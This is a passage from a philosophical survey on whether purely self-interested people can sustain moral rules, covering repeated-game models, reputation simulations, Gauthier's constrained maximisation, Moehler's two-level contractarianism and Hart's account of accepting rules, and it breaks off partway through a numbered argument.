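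The traders don't need to value keeping promises for its own sake. On Friday each still makes whichever choice is best from that moment on, and for a patient enough trader that is now to send the goods. Carrying out the threat is also modularly rational, because a trader whose partner has stopped sending goods gets 0 by sending their own goods and 1 by keeping them.

Repetition has in effect turned a mixed-motive game into a coordination game. If δ is 0.8 and each trader chooses between grim trigger and cheating every month, the total payoffs are as follows.

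| | Second trader uses grim trigger | Second trader always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader uses grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **First trader always cheats** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

If both use grim trigger, neither gains by switching alone, since switching would yield 9 instead of 15. This is how Hardin could treat honest trade as a convention. But if both always cheat, neither gains by switching alone either.

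The arrangement would break down if both traders knew that their twelfth exchange would be the last. They would cheat in the twelfth. Nothing they did in the eleventh could then affect the twelfth, so they would cheat in the eleventh as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. In theory, it applies even to a series of a million exchanges, if both traders know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on. Real traders are seldom in this position, though one of them may learn privately that he is about to go out of business. A defender of self-interest can accept that he will then cheat, because she claims only that the rule would last, and a rule can survive some breaches.

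### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of many stable ways to play the repeated game. The folk theorem is a family of results about which outcomes can be stable. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be stable as long as it gives each of them more on average than he could guarantee himself without the others' cooperation.

Steady honesty can be stable because it gives each trader 3 a month, more than the 1 that each can guarantee by always cheating. It can also be stable for the second trader to send the goods every month and the first to send them only every other month. The first then averages 4 a month and the second 1.5. The second trader has good reason to complain, but she would do even worse if cooperation ended. Neither trader gains by departing from this arrangement if any departure would end cooperation and both value next month's payoff at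 least 0.85 times as much as this month's.

Vanderschraaf describes similar equilibria, in which people put up with an occasional double-cross because starting a cycle of punishment would hurt them more. He concludes that "Rationality alone does not explain reciprocal cooperation." The theorem identifies which patterns of behaviour could last once people had adopted them, and constant cheating is one of them. Hobbes's reply to the Foole therefore works in a community where others reward honesty and shun cheats, but Hobbes needed a further reason to think the Foole lived in one.

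The British economist Ken Binmore looks for that further reason in biological and cultural evolution. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats a society's moral arrangements as an equilibrium of the repeated "game of life", and he argues that norms of fairness evolved because they help people settle on one equilibrium out of many. Once they have, each person does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. Morality therefore has a large role in Binmore's theory, but people do not have to act against their own interests to follow its rules.

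### Mistakes and group size

Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis found that cooperation based on reciprocity evolves much less easily in groups than in pairs. Gaus describes simulations from their book *A Cooperative Species* (2011) in which agents occasionally made errors in reciprocating. Even when errors were infrequent, cooperation seldom evolved in groups of more than 10 and essentially never in groups of more than 15. Gaus cites estimates that humans evolved in groups of 150 to 200, although the bands people lived in from day to day may have been smaller.

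Group size matters because accidental failures come sooner in larger groups. If each member accidentally fails to do his part in one round out of a hundred, a group of ten will go about ten rounds on average before the first failure, but a group of a hundred will typically have one within the first two. In a joint project such as digging a ditch, a member who retaliates by putting down his spade also hurts everyone who was still digging, and they may treat this as a new offence.

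A more forgiving policy would help. People could resume cooperation after a fixed period of punishment, as several models allow. But Vanderschraaf points out that forgiveness requires more information, since people have to know when somebody offended, as well as whether he did, to know when to stop punishing him.

The simulations also concern whether cooperation evolves through reciprocity, which is different from whether it can last. A large group might form from small cooperative groups and keep their habits. This is only a partial reply, because accidents would still happen in the merged group. A better reply for defenders of self-interest is that members of a large group don't have to punish everybody for one person's offence if they can find out who committed it and refuse to deal with him.

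### Reputation

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori extended the theory of repeated games to people who keep changing partners. In his models, self-interested agents cooperate because others will sanction them if they cheat, even if their victims never meet them again. He found that this can sometimes work even when each agent knows only what has happened to him. The sanction then spreads by contagion. An agent whose partner cheats him starts cheating others, they do the same, and cooperation eventually breaks down for everyone, including the original cheat.

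In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate contagion with large groups, where people know little about each other's past behaviour. Members of small groups can observe one another accurately and threaten to exclude an offender. Contagion is a strange way for a large society to protect its rules, because it punishes mostly innocent people and a single mistake could set it off. It may also spread too slowly to deter someone who plans to retire soon.

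Kandori's other main result assumes better information. If everyone carries a label that changes in a fixed way according to how they behave, a version of the folk theorem holds for the whole community. Vanderschraaf uses a similar model but adds the option of refusing to deal with someone, which is closer to what Hobbes and Hume had in mind. In his "Humean strategy", people keep their agreements with innocent partners and refuse to make any with guilty ones. A person becomes guilty by cheating an innocent partner or by dealing with a guilty one. If the members of a community are patient enough and all learn from a reliable source who is guilty, each does best by following this strategy as long as the others do.

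Vanderschraaf then asks what happens when people must rely on gossip alone for information about each other. He builds on Gaylord and D'Andria's 1998 computer model, in which agents wander around a grid of 2,500 cells, 70% of them occupied, and can trade when they come face to face. Half are Humeans and half are Fooles, who cheat any partner who hasn't already cheated them. When a Humean trades with someone, the two exchange blacklists of people who have cheated. Over 500 rounds, the Fooles' bad reputation spread quickly, and they did far worse than the Humeans.

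But these Fooles never lied. Vanderschraaf changed them so that they cheated at random a third of the time and blacklisted their victims. Humeans who believed these blacklists began to shun innocent people, and the Fooles now did better on average than the Humeans throughout the run.

The result depended on the mix of Humeans and Fooles in the population. The lying Fooles led at first but eventually fell behind when three quarters of the population were Humeans. When three quarters were Fooles, the Humeans' average total was below zero and kept falling, so they would have done better by refusing every trade. Greedier Fooles also did worse. In an evenly divided population, Fooles who cheated three quarters of the time had lost their lead by about the 600th round. Even Fooles who always cheated and never lied came out ahead when they made up 95% of the population.

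Vanderschraaf presents these simulations as simple experiments, and each reported result comes from a single run. The Humeans in them are also very gullible. A real trader might suspect someone whose blacklist was full of people nobody else had complained about. But liars could adapt too, so the simulations give good reason to doubt that gossip always protects honest people. Gaus cites this work when he warns that reputation is very sensitive to the quality of information.

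An institution that makes reliable information public might solve the problem. Vanderschraaf discusses a model of medieval trade fairs by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in which a trader who thinks somebody has cheated him can pay a judge to hear his complaint. A merchant whom the judge finds guilty must pay compensation or lose future trade at the fair. The judge doesn't need soldiers, and later work found that cooperation survives his mistakes if they are rare enough. Vanderschraaf suggests that a society might need something like this judge instead of Hobbes's coercive sovereign.

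Merchants have traded without a sovereign to enforce their agreements in practice too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who relied on agents overseas. The usual account is that they kept these agents honest by refusing to hire any who had cheated one of them. This shows that reputation can support long-distance trade, but not that the traders were purely self-interested, since they also belonged to a close community with a shared religion.

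### Who punishes those who fail to punish

A narrowly self-interested person won't make a sacrifice to punish a cheat she will never meet again, but she often loses little or nothing by refusing to trade with a known cheat. A man whose reputation is already ruined has nothing to gain by sending the goods, so anyone who deals with him should expect to receive nothing and loses nothing by turning him away.

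Exclusion doesn't work against everyone. A village may be reluctant to shun its only doctor, and people downstream of a tannery can't avoid its waste by refusing to buy its leather. Stopping a violent man may require somebody to take a serious risk. In such cases self-interested people will punish only if failing to punish would be worse for them. That seems to require somebody to punish those who don't punish, somebody to punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end.

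The Humean strategy avoids the series with a single rule, under which anyone who deals with a guilty person becomes guilty. Anyone who then deals with the newly guilty person becomes guilty too, and so on indefinitely. To apply the rule, people need to know a great deal about who has dealt with whom, and whether the other party was guilty at the time.

Binmore gives an example in which self-interest alone sustains a rule, even though the victims of a breach can't retaliate. Only a mother and her daughter are alive at any time. Each woman bakes two loaves when she is young, has a daughter, and is then too old to bake. Bread doesn't keep, and every woman would rather have one loaf in youth and one in old age than two in youth and none later. A hungry old mother has no way to punish a daughter who eats both loaves. But suppose each daughter gives her mother a loaf if, and only if, the mother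 followed the same rule when she was young. A daughter who keeps both loaves from a deserving mother will get nothing from her own daughter. A daughter who feeds an undeserving mother will also get nothing, so daughters have a reason to carry out the punishment.

This arrangement requires each daughter to know how her mother behaved before the daughter was born and to expect her own daughter to apply the rule, though it might look like filial duty to an outsider. If she stops expecting that, it is in her interest to eat both loaves.

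The same kind of structure could keep Kant's devilish officials honest if they watched one another in a circle, each reporting the next one's misconduct because someone else would report him if he didn't. But this depends on what the officials expect of each other. If most of them come to believe that the others take bribes, an official who reports honestly may only get himself into trouble.

Punishers might not have to disapprove of what they punish. The survey *Norms in Law and Economics* notes that third-party sanctions commonly reflect a belief that somebody has violated an obligation, but that in theory third-party enforcement can exist merely as a convention. *The Evolution of Norms* uses "social norm" only for rules with third-party sanctions, and reports a formal result confirming the intuition that behavioural rules without sanctions are unimportant.

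In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) show how self-interested people might coordinate punishment without a ruler. Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that the seller makes a profit of 4 from each buyer every month and sometimes has a chance to save 6 by sending one of them inferior goods. If only that buyer boycotts him the next month, he loses 4 and still comes out ahead. If both do, he loses 8, which is enough to deter him if he values profit next month at 75% or more of the same profit now.

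The buyers don't care about each other, and each has a private view of what counts as inferior. They therefore need what Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic", an institution such as a guild or a group of village elders that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. The institution cannot enforce its rulings.

A buyer who has received good cloth loses something by boycotting the seller for a month. She does it because the others would otherwise conclude that the institution's rulings no longer served her well enough for her to defend them, and they would expect no effective boycott in future. The seller could then cheat her too. She has reason to join in if the rulings agree with her own judgement often enough and she thinks the other buyer probably finds them useful too.

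This gives a punisher a selfish reason to punish, but the reason is strong because there are only two buyers and the boycott fails unless both join. In a market with ten thousand buyers, one who quietly kept buying would hardly change what anybody expected. Hadfield and Weingast set out to show that such an order can be stable, and they leave how it arises to later work.

Larger societies might pay specialists to punish. Julien Lie-Panis, Léo Fitouchi and two colleagues argued in *The social leverage effect* (2024) that institutions turn weak concerns about reputation into strong incentives to cooperate. For example, a villager who cares only a little about his good name might still pay a small monthly charge for a watchman, because refusing would save him little and his neighbours would notice. The watchman's fines could deter thefts that concern for reputation alone would not prevent. Somebody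 still has to keep the watchman honest, but monitoring him is easier than monitoring the whole village.

### Rigid rules without internalisation

People often treat rules as binding regardless of the consequences. Internalisation could explain this, but Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, suggest instead that rigid rules protect cooperation when people can't tell a good excuse from a bad one. They imagine two roommates who agree that each will clean when it seems to be their turn. If Alice leaves the kitchen dirty and says she is overwhelmed with work, Bob can't tell whether this is true. A rule that she must clean every Sunday will sometimes make her clean when she really is ill, but Bob can see whether she has followed it.

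In the model, each person first decides whether to contribute to a collective project. In a numerical example, contributing costs 2 for the one person in five who is facing hardship and 0.5 for everyone else. It brings the others a benefit of 0.75, so people in hardship would ideally not contribute. Everyone can see who contributed, but someone who shirks without an excuse has some chance of being mistaken for a person in hardship.

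Each person then meets a series of new partners, who decide whether to trust him. If a partner trusts him, the partner loses 1 and he gains 2. He can then give up 1 so that the partner gains 2, or he can keep everything. People differ only in how much weight they give to the future, and the more patient they are, the more they want later partners to trust them.

Under a rigid norm, partners trust only contributors, while under a flexible norm they also trust anyone who appears to have been in hardship. Since a partner spends 1 in the hope of getting 2 back, trusting a group makes sense only if at least half its members repay.

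For example, take 100 people, 70 of them patient enough to repay trust and 30 so impatient that they always shirk and cheat. Under the flexible norm, the 20 people in hardship don't contribute, and 14 of them would repay trust. Another 24 impatient people aren't in hardship. If four in ten of them successfully fake it, about 10 join the 20 with a real excuse. Only 14 of the roughly 30 people who seem to have an excuse would then repay trust, so partners stop trusting them and the flexible norm fails. If only one in ten false excuses succeeds, 14 out of about 22 would repay trust and the flexible norm can survive.

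The rigid norm can survive in the harder case because everybody who contributes in this example also repays. In the full model, it also gets contributions from some people who would shirk if they had a chance of passing for someone in hardship, because it accepts no excuses. Its disadvantage is that the most patient people contribute even in hardship, spending 2 to give the others 0.75. Lie-Panis and colleagues find that the flexible norm breaks down first as people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake. If people are impatient enough, the rigid norm breaks down too.

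The model predicts that people will be more flexible with friends than with strangers, and will accept visible hardships more readily than hidden ones. The paper gives the example of women in late pregnancy, who often get a seat on public transport, while women in early pregnancy seldom do, though they may need one just as much. The example fits the model, but the paper reports no new data to test it.

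In the model by Lie-Panis and colleagues, agents don't need to internalise a rule to follow it. They follow it when the trust they gain is worth more to them than what they give up, and break it otherwise. If the model is right, a society's condemnation of theft without exceptions doesn't show that its members give the rule any weight apart from their own interests. Lie-Panis and colleagues acknowledge that real moral norms also involve a felt obligation to conform, which their model leaves out.

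Their model also leaves partners uncertain only about people's reasons, since they always see whether someone contributed and whether he last repaid trust or cheated. Hume's knave steals only when he expects nobody to find out, so he doesn't need an excuse and would do just as well under a rigid rule as under a flexible one.

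## Social contracts designed for purely instrumental reasoners

Repeated dealings and reputation give self-interested people a reason to keep many rules, but do little to protect a single deal between strangers, or one in which nobody would notice a breach. Some contractarian philosophers, who justify rules by the agreement of people pursuing their own interests, have tried to fill this gap without assuming that people already care about rules. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people have reason to change how they choose. Moehler instead looks for a rule so undemanding that they would keep it without changing how they choose.

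### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) takes up the Foole's question of why anybody should keep an agreement just because it was rational to make it. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves her own goals, so in a single exchange by post she sends an empty box. A constrained maximiser sends the goods if she expects the other trader to send his, and otherwise cheats as a straightforward maximiser would. She keeps her word even to someone she will never deal with again, so her motive is not to protect her reputation. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) quotes Gauthier as insisting that constrained maximisation "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

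Gauthier's agents keep only agreements that are roughly fair, and he measures fairness by the share of their possible gain that each party gives up. Without a deal, each trader in the repeated game gets 1 a month. The most that either could get while leaving the other with at least 1 is about 4.33, a gain of 3.33. One stable arrangement gave the first trader an average of 4 a month and the second only 1.5. The first trader therefore gains 3 and gives up 10% of his possible gain, while the second gains 0.5 and gives up 85% of hers. If both always send the goods, each gains 2 and gives up 40%. Gauthier's principle of "minimax relative concession" favours the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible, which in this case is the one where both always send the goods.

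Whether the disposition benefits those who have it depends on how well people can recognise one another's dispositions. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in a population that meets at random. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p*, send the goods and get 3 each. Otherwise they both cheat and get 1 each. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser with probability *q*, and then she gets 0 and he gets 5. Otherwise both get 1. Two straightforward maximisers always get 1 each.

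A constrained maximiser therefore averages

*r*(3*p* + 1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*,

and a straightforward maximiser averages

*r*(5*q* + 1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*rq*.

The constrained maximiser does better when 2*rp* is greater than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* is 0.8, *q* must be below |
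|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 2.06 | about 0.39 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 6.5 | about 0.12 |
| 1% | 51.5 | about 0.016 |

If pairs of constrained maximisers recognise each other four times in five and make up half the population, they can trust almost one cheat in three and still benefit from their disposition. If they make up only a hundredth of the population, they would not benefit if they trusted even one cheat in sixty. If people's characters were completely hidden, a constrained maximiser would be as likely to trust a cheat as another constrained maximiser, and would never benefit from her disposition. If everybody's character were obvious, *q* would be zero and the disposition would be beneficial as long as somebody else had it too. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

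### Faking the disposition

A cheat who can pass for a constrained maximiser gets the benefits of the disposition without accepting the constraint. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) says that Gauthier expected people to get better at detecting each other's dispositions, which would raise *p* and make constraint more rewarding. But cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding theirs, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the detectors will stay ahead. She also points out that honest people must be able to exclude the cheats they spot, a condition that Gauthier mentions but hardly develops.

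There is some evidence that people are translucent. Spiekermann (2008), in *Norms and Games*, cites an experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in which people talked for 30 minutes before playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The conversation improved their predictions of who would cooperate, even though the players could not find out afterwards who had cheated them. But many strangers spend less than half an hour together before a trade, and a practised swindler may be harder to read than an ordinary participant.

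Spiekermann argues that weak translucency can be enough if people pool their judgements. Suppose half the traders are constrained maximisers, who send goods only to people they judge to be constrained too. If their individual judgements are right six times in ten, constrained maximisers get an average payoff of 1.52 and cheats get 1.8. If they instead follow the majority view of 25 people who judge independently with the same accuracy, they will be right about 85% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average about 1.83 and cheats about 1.31. These figures allow for constrained maximisers who misjudge and cheat one another.

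The improvement depends on the judgements being independent. A cheat whose charm deceives one person will probably deceive others, and if all 25 have heard the same false rumour, they are no more reliable than one of them. Vanderschraaf's lying Fooles did well by spreading such rumours.

Another difficulty is that the inequality treats *r* as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works for a single person joining a population that follows rules without choosing rationally. If everyone chooses a disposition rationally, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and Franssen finds that two rational actors would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. With the traders' payoffs, a lone constrained maximiser among cheats would average 1 − *q*, while the cheats would get 1. A society of straightforward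 maximisers is therefore also stable, much as constant cheating was in the repeated game.

### Whether keeping the agreement is rational

Even when having the disposition benefits someone, acting on it might not be rational. Suppose the traders send their goods in turn. The first trader can see that the second is a constrained maximiser, so she sends her goods and they arrive safely. The second trader would now get 5 by sending an empty box and 3 by keeping his word. MacIntosh points out that the second trader's reason for acquiring the disposition is now a reason to get rid of it. If he could do that, the first trader would have had no reason to trust him, so he would have wanted a disposition he couldn't get rid of. But this explains only why he wanted to be bound, not why it is rational to keep his word. In MacIntosh's view, it was rational for him to acquire a disposition that would later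 make him act irrationally.

This fits Gaus's complaint that Gauthier merely changes what "rational" means, and Moehler essentially agrees with it.

Gauthier's defence is that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected this inference. A shopkeeper, for example, might deter extortionists by making himself so hot-tempered that he would burn down his own shop rather than pay them. If the gang demands money anyway, burning down the shop is still irrational. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier's reasons for identifying rationality with maximising utility also threaten to undermine his attack on straightforward maximising.

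Gauthier's defenders can reply that the trader and the shopkeeper are in different positions. The trader who keeps his word gets 3, more than the 1 he would have got if nobody had trusted him. The shopkeeper loses his shop, and would have done better if he had never acquired his temper.

Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" relies on this kind of comparison. As Spiekermann summarises it, people choose to cooperate and then stick to their plan despite the temptation to defect. A modularly rational second trader foresees that he will cheat once the goods arrive. The first trader foresees it too, so she sends nothing and both get a payoff of 1. He could win her trust with a deposit that he would lose if he cheated, but if arranging this reduced his payoff by 0.5, he would get 2.5. A resolute second trader gets the full 3, provided the first trader can tell that he is resolute.

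Gauthier adopted this approach himself in the 1990s. Uzan-Milofsky describes how Gauthier came to think that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong starting point, and that a theory of cooperation should instead explain how people can assure one another that they will carry out their plans.

A critic can still say that the first trader has already trusted the second by the time he has to act, so he no longer gains anything from being the sort of person she would trust. The disagreement is about whether reason should assess single acts or whole plans, and adding up the payoffs won't settle it. Either way, a resolute trader is not a narrow instrumental reasoner, because he doesn't choose each act afresh. He need not have internalised a moral rule either. A burglar can be resolute about a plan to rob a bank, and someone who abandons a plan may think he was weak without thinking he wronged anybody.

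### Whether this is internalisation under another name

MacIntosh finds two accounts of the constrained maximiser in Gauthier's book. In the first, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her cooperate whatever she wants at the time. It's then hard to see how she cooperates voluntarily, as Gauthier says she does. In the second, which MacIntosh prefers, she acquires a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, and it is strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. But then she is doing what she most wants, and Gauthier can no longer say that she is holding herself back.

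The preference MacIntosh describes is much like the internalised rule "send the goods if the other does", which made cheating a cooperator worth less to the two traders. Gauthier sometimes describes moral people in similar terms. In a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, he writes that a just person who sees that an action is just "finds her feelings engaged by that recognition". He also expected people's upbringing to make them feel guilty about cheating, though he did not want his argument to depend on that guilt.

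Uzan-Milofsky argues that a constrained maximiser who keeps agreements only because others would otherwise spot her and exclude her resembles Hobbes's subject, who obeys because he fears the sovereign. Gauthier wanted a moral answer to the Foole, so in Uzan-Milofsky's view his agents must have internalised the constraint, and calculation alone can't make them do this.

Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, similarly objects that Gauthier does not explain how people internalise the disposition. Seeing that it would be useful is not enough to acquire it, just as an insomniac doesn't fall asleep by seeing that sleep would do him good. Chiotis suggests that people acquire it through repeated dealings, which give rise to social conventions. These conventions support cooperation and help people learn one another's dispositions. Over long periods, more efficient conventions replace less efficient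 ones.

This account is more realistic, but as long as the conventions reward honesty, straightforward maximisers will be honest too. Spiekermann quotes the philosopher Peter Danielson, who makes the same point about tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Danielson denies that tit-for-tat is a moral principle, because in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it serves the agent's interest. The test comes when someone brought up among such conventions meets a stranger she could safely cheat. If she still sends the goods, she may be acting from habit or may have internalised the rule, and Chiotis's account of how conventions reward cooperation is compatible with both.

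Gauthier gives instrumental reasoners a reason to internalise moral rules, as in the example of the trader's pill, but he does not show that they could sustain those rules without internalising them.

The inequality still matters for people who never do the calculation. Spiekermann borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people usually act on their ordinary commitments without thinking of their own interests, but reconsider when the sacrifice becomes too large. If cheats fool constrained people too often, those people may give up the constraint, even if they didn't adopt it for gain.

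### Moehler's two levels

Moehler keeps the orthodox view of rationality and tries to limit what people must agree on. His theory has two levels. The first is a society's ordinary moral rules, which people have reason to follow because the rules express ideals they share. At this level he largely accepts Gaus's case for rule-following punishers. The second level applies only to disputes that moral argument has failed to settle.

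Suppose two villages share a spring. The hill village believes the first settlers have first claim to the water, while the valley village believes water belongs to everyone equally. They have argued, appealed to custom and asked an outsider to arbitrate, all without success. Neither can live with the dispute unresolved, and both are considering force. Moehler calls such disputes "cases of conflict". Both villages may be full of people who have internalised moral rules, which may be partly why they can't agree.

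He asks what rule people would choose for such cases if they reasoned as *homo prudens*, his name for a prudent agent who cares about the future as well as the present. Such an agent may have almost any goals, including spiteful ones, but has no interest in helping an opponent. She wants to stay alive, and she values the long-term benefits of peace more than holding out in any one dispute. The theory does not cover fanatics who would rather fight than give way. Messina and Wiens (2020) note in *Morals From Rationality Alone?* that it also excludes people who insist on their favourite moral principle even when that leads to violence.

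To choose a rule for a whole society, such agents must anticipate how other people will behave. Moehler therefore has them reason as an "empathetic contractor", who draws on her own experience to imagine how others, including people unlike herself, would act in a conflict. She chooses behind what he calls a "veil of uncertainty", knowing what the world is like but not which disputes she will be involved in or whether she will be the stronger party. Moehler considers this realistic because nobody knows these things about their own future.

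He argues that she would choose the "weak principle of universalization". It lets people pursue their interests in a conflict as long as their opponents can start from a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods can provide one. Above that level, each side gets a share that reflects its bargaining power.

Messina and Wiens calculate what this would mean, using the fuller version of the theory in Moehler's book *Minimal Morality* (2018). Suppose the spring's water is worth 100 a year, and that fighting over it would leave the hill village with 40 and the valley village with 10. Peace therefore saves 50. A standard bargaining rule, the Nash bargaining solution, would give each village what it could get by fighting plus half the saving, so the hill village would get 65 and the valley village 35.

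Suppose the valley village needs 20 to live on. Messina and Wiens read the weak principle as first giving it the missing 10 and then counting 20 as its fallback amount. That leaves 90 to divide, which is 30 more than the combined fallback amounts of 40 and 20. Each village gets half of that 30, so the hill village ends up with 55 and the valley village with 45.

But the valley village could already have lived on 35, so the hill village seems to have no prudent reason to give up the other 10. If the valley village needed 50, the hill village would have more reason to worry about an attack, but the same calculation would leave it with only 25, less than it could get by fighting. Messina and Wiens prove that this happens whenever the Nash solution leaves the weaker side without enough to live on. They conclude that Moehler's argument relies on an interest in starting from an adequate minimum,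 which is not part of instrumental rationality as economists usually understand it.

They also argue that prudence does not single out the weak principle. If the two villages expect to follow some other division, such as 50 each, neither gains by departing from it on its own, because both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any division that gives the hill village more than 40 and the valley village more than 10. To rule out the alternatives, Moehler assumes that rational agents insist on a share that reflects their bargaining power. Messina and Wiens reply that a rational agent adjusts to what she expects the other side to do, so she may settle for less.

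Moehler could answer that generous terms might make peace more productive in the long run. Messina and Wiens acknowledge this but point out that it needs further assumptions and might favour other rules just as much. Moehler could also appeal to the veil of uncertainty, since someone who doesn't know whether she will be weak has a reason to want a guaranteed minimum. But when a dispute arises, the hill villagers know that they are strong. They can see that they once had reason to choose the principle and still ask what they would gain by following it now, as the second trader could when the goods arrived.

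### A cheat whom nobody sees

Moehler nevertheless claims that every member of society benefits from following the weak principle whenever it applies, provided that the others follow it too. He reasons that the principle imposes only the restrictions necessary for peace, so breaking it endangers peace, which prudent agents value more than anything they could win in a single dispute. They don't need a conscience or a special kind of rationality to comply, because compliance is best even for somebody who decides case by case.

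This is persuasive for an open breach. If the hill village seized the spring, the valley village would notice at once and might fight. But suppose a farmer from the hill village could lay a pipe at night and take a little more than the settlement allows. The flow varies with the weather, so nobody would notice. She would get more water without putting the peace at risk, so if she reasons prudently, she will lay the pipe.

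Moehler's claim faces a problem whether or not the principle forbids secret pipes. If the principle forbids only what would endanger peace, it permits the farmer's pipe, and following it still pays. But every farmer in both villages could reason in the same way, and if enough of them did, the spring would run low and the settlement would collapse. If the principle does forbid secret pipes, it forbids some acts that would pay, and the problem of compliance returns.

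Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, discusses a version of this problem from Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, challenging Socrates to defend morality, describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and claims that a just man who owned one would steal like anybody else. Moehler treats this as a plausible picture of how people behave when they need not fear social sanctions. He also describes Hume's solution, in which people who live under a convention for long enough come to value it for its own sake. Moehler cannot use this solution at the second level, where he wants the rule to bind even people who have no moral ideals strong enough to guide their behaviour.

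He instead requires society to institutionalise the rule, because people's moral feelings may not support it. Society must set up regulating institutions, and every member must sign an actual contract with them. Those who have reached the age of consent sign first, and children and new citizens sign later. He thinks signing makes people aware of how much they depend on one another.

If following the rule were always in people's interest, it might seem strange that they should have to sign up to it. One possible reason is that they need to know which rule the others will follow. An institution could tell them by announcing the rule, as the guild or village elders do in Hadfield and Weingast's model. But the farmer already knows the rule and expects the others to follow it, so an announcement won't stop her from breaking it. Having signed up to it won't stop her either, because a narrow instrumental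 reasoner gives no weight to a past promise.

Inspectors who looked for hidden pipes and imposed fines could stop her. Following the rule would then be in her interest because of the sanctions, which Moehler had hoped to make unnecessary, and the inspectors would still miss some pipes. They would also need a reason to turn down bribes.

The objection is less serious for disputes over things that are hard to take in secret, such as land or public office, and Moehler designed the second level for dangerous conflicts, not for petty theft. He also assumes that people resemble Gaus's rule-following punishers in most of their dealings. Such an inspector might report an illegal pipe even if her cousin had laid it and nobody would ever know she had seen it.

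## What it means to accept a rule, and whether rules can exist without it

Moehler's farmer gains from her secret pipe only because the other farmers keep to the settlement. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that if everyone in a society regarded its rules as she does, the society would have no rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), as quoted in Baurmann's *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* (2009), Hart says that unless the internal point of view is widespread, "there could not logically be any rules".

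Gaus argues that large-scale cooperation would break down if nobody cared about rules, which evidence could in principle disprove. Hart's claim is about what it is for a rule to exist. If Hart is right, a society of pure calculators might be perfectly orderly but would have no rules, because its members would only be behaving regularly.

### Rules and habits

Hart was arguing against the theory, associated with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that laws are orders backed by threats. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he imagines a gunman who tells someone to hand over his money. The victim was obliged to hand it over, since he did so to avoid being shot, but he had no obligation to. A man who has bribed the police may still have an obligation to report for military service, even though there is no chance of punishment. So saying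 that someone has an obligation means more than predicting that he will suffer if he ignores it. People who accept a rule treat a breach as a reason to punish, as well as a sign that punishment is likely.

In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro lists three differences Hart sees between social rules and shared habits. People criticise those who break a rule, regard this criticism as legitimate, and treat the rule as a standard for the whole group, whereas they can share a habit without noticing it. If the men of a town take off their hats in church, rebuke anyone who doesn't, and think the rebuke is justified, they have a rule about hats.

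Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, reports two objections to treating these features as a definition. People generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, and would probably scold someone who didn't, but they have no rule about it. A vegetarian among meat eaters can sensibly say that there is a moral rule against killing animals for food, although nobody around her follows it. Her rule is not a social-moral rule, because her neighbours don't hold one another to it. The kerb is a harder case, because people criticise foolishness as well as wrongdoing. Adams argues that Hart only meant to remind his readers how following a rule differs from behaving regularly, not to state the conditions under which rules exist.

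Accepting a rule in Hart's sense also requires less than internalising it. As Shapiro explains, someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, criticises people who break it, doesn't object when others criticise them too, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong". Hart allows that people may do all this out of habit, a wish to fit in, or a calculation of their long-term interests. A judge might accept the law for his salary. So even if a rule can exist only if people accept it, none of them has to treat it as a reason in itself.

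Hart also asks less of citizens than of officials. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the next chapter of his book, he discusses the "rule of recognition", which people use to identify the law. In Britain it included the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Judges have to treat it as a common standard and criticise colleagues who ignore it, or the legal system will lose its unity. Ordinary citizens need only obey, for any reason. Waldron (1999), in *All We Like Sheep*, quotes an extreme case Hart describes, in which only the officials accept the system's tests of what counts as law. Hart says such a society "might be deplorably sheeplike", and the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he would still say it had a legal system.

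Most social-moral rules have no officials to enforce them. If a man's neighbours don't reproach him for breaking his promises, probably nobody will, so a moral rule seems to need wider acceptance than a law does.

### Wanting other people to follow a rule

Baurmann sets out Hart's argument in steps:

1. A social rule exists in a group.
2. If a social rule exists in a group, a normative standard exists there.
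3. A normative standard exists in a group only if enough members accept it as a standard.
4. Anyone who accepts it as a standard sees the rule from the internal point of view.

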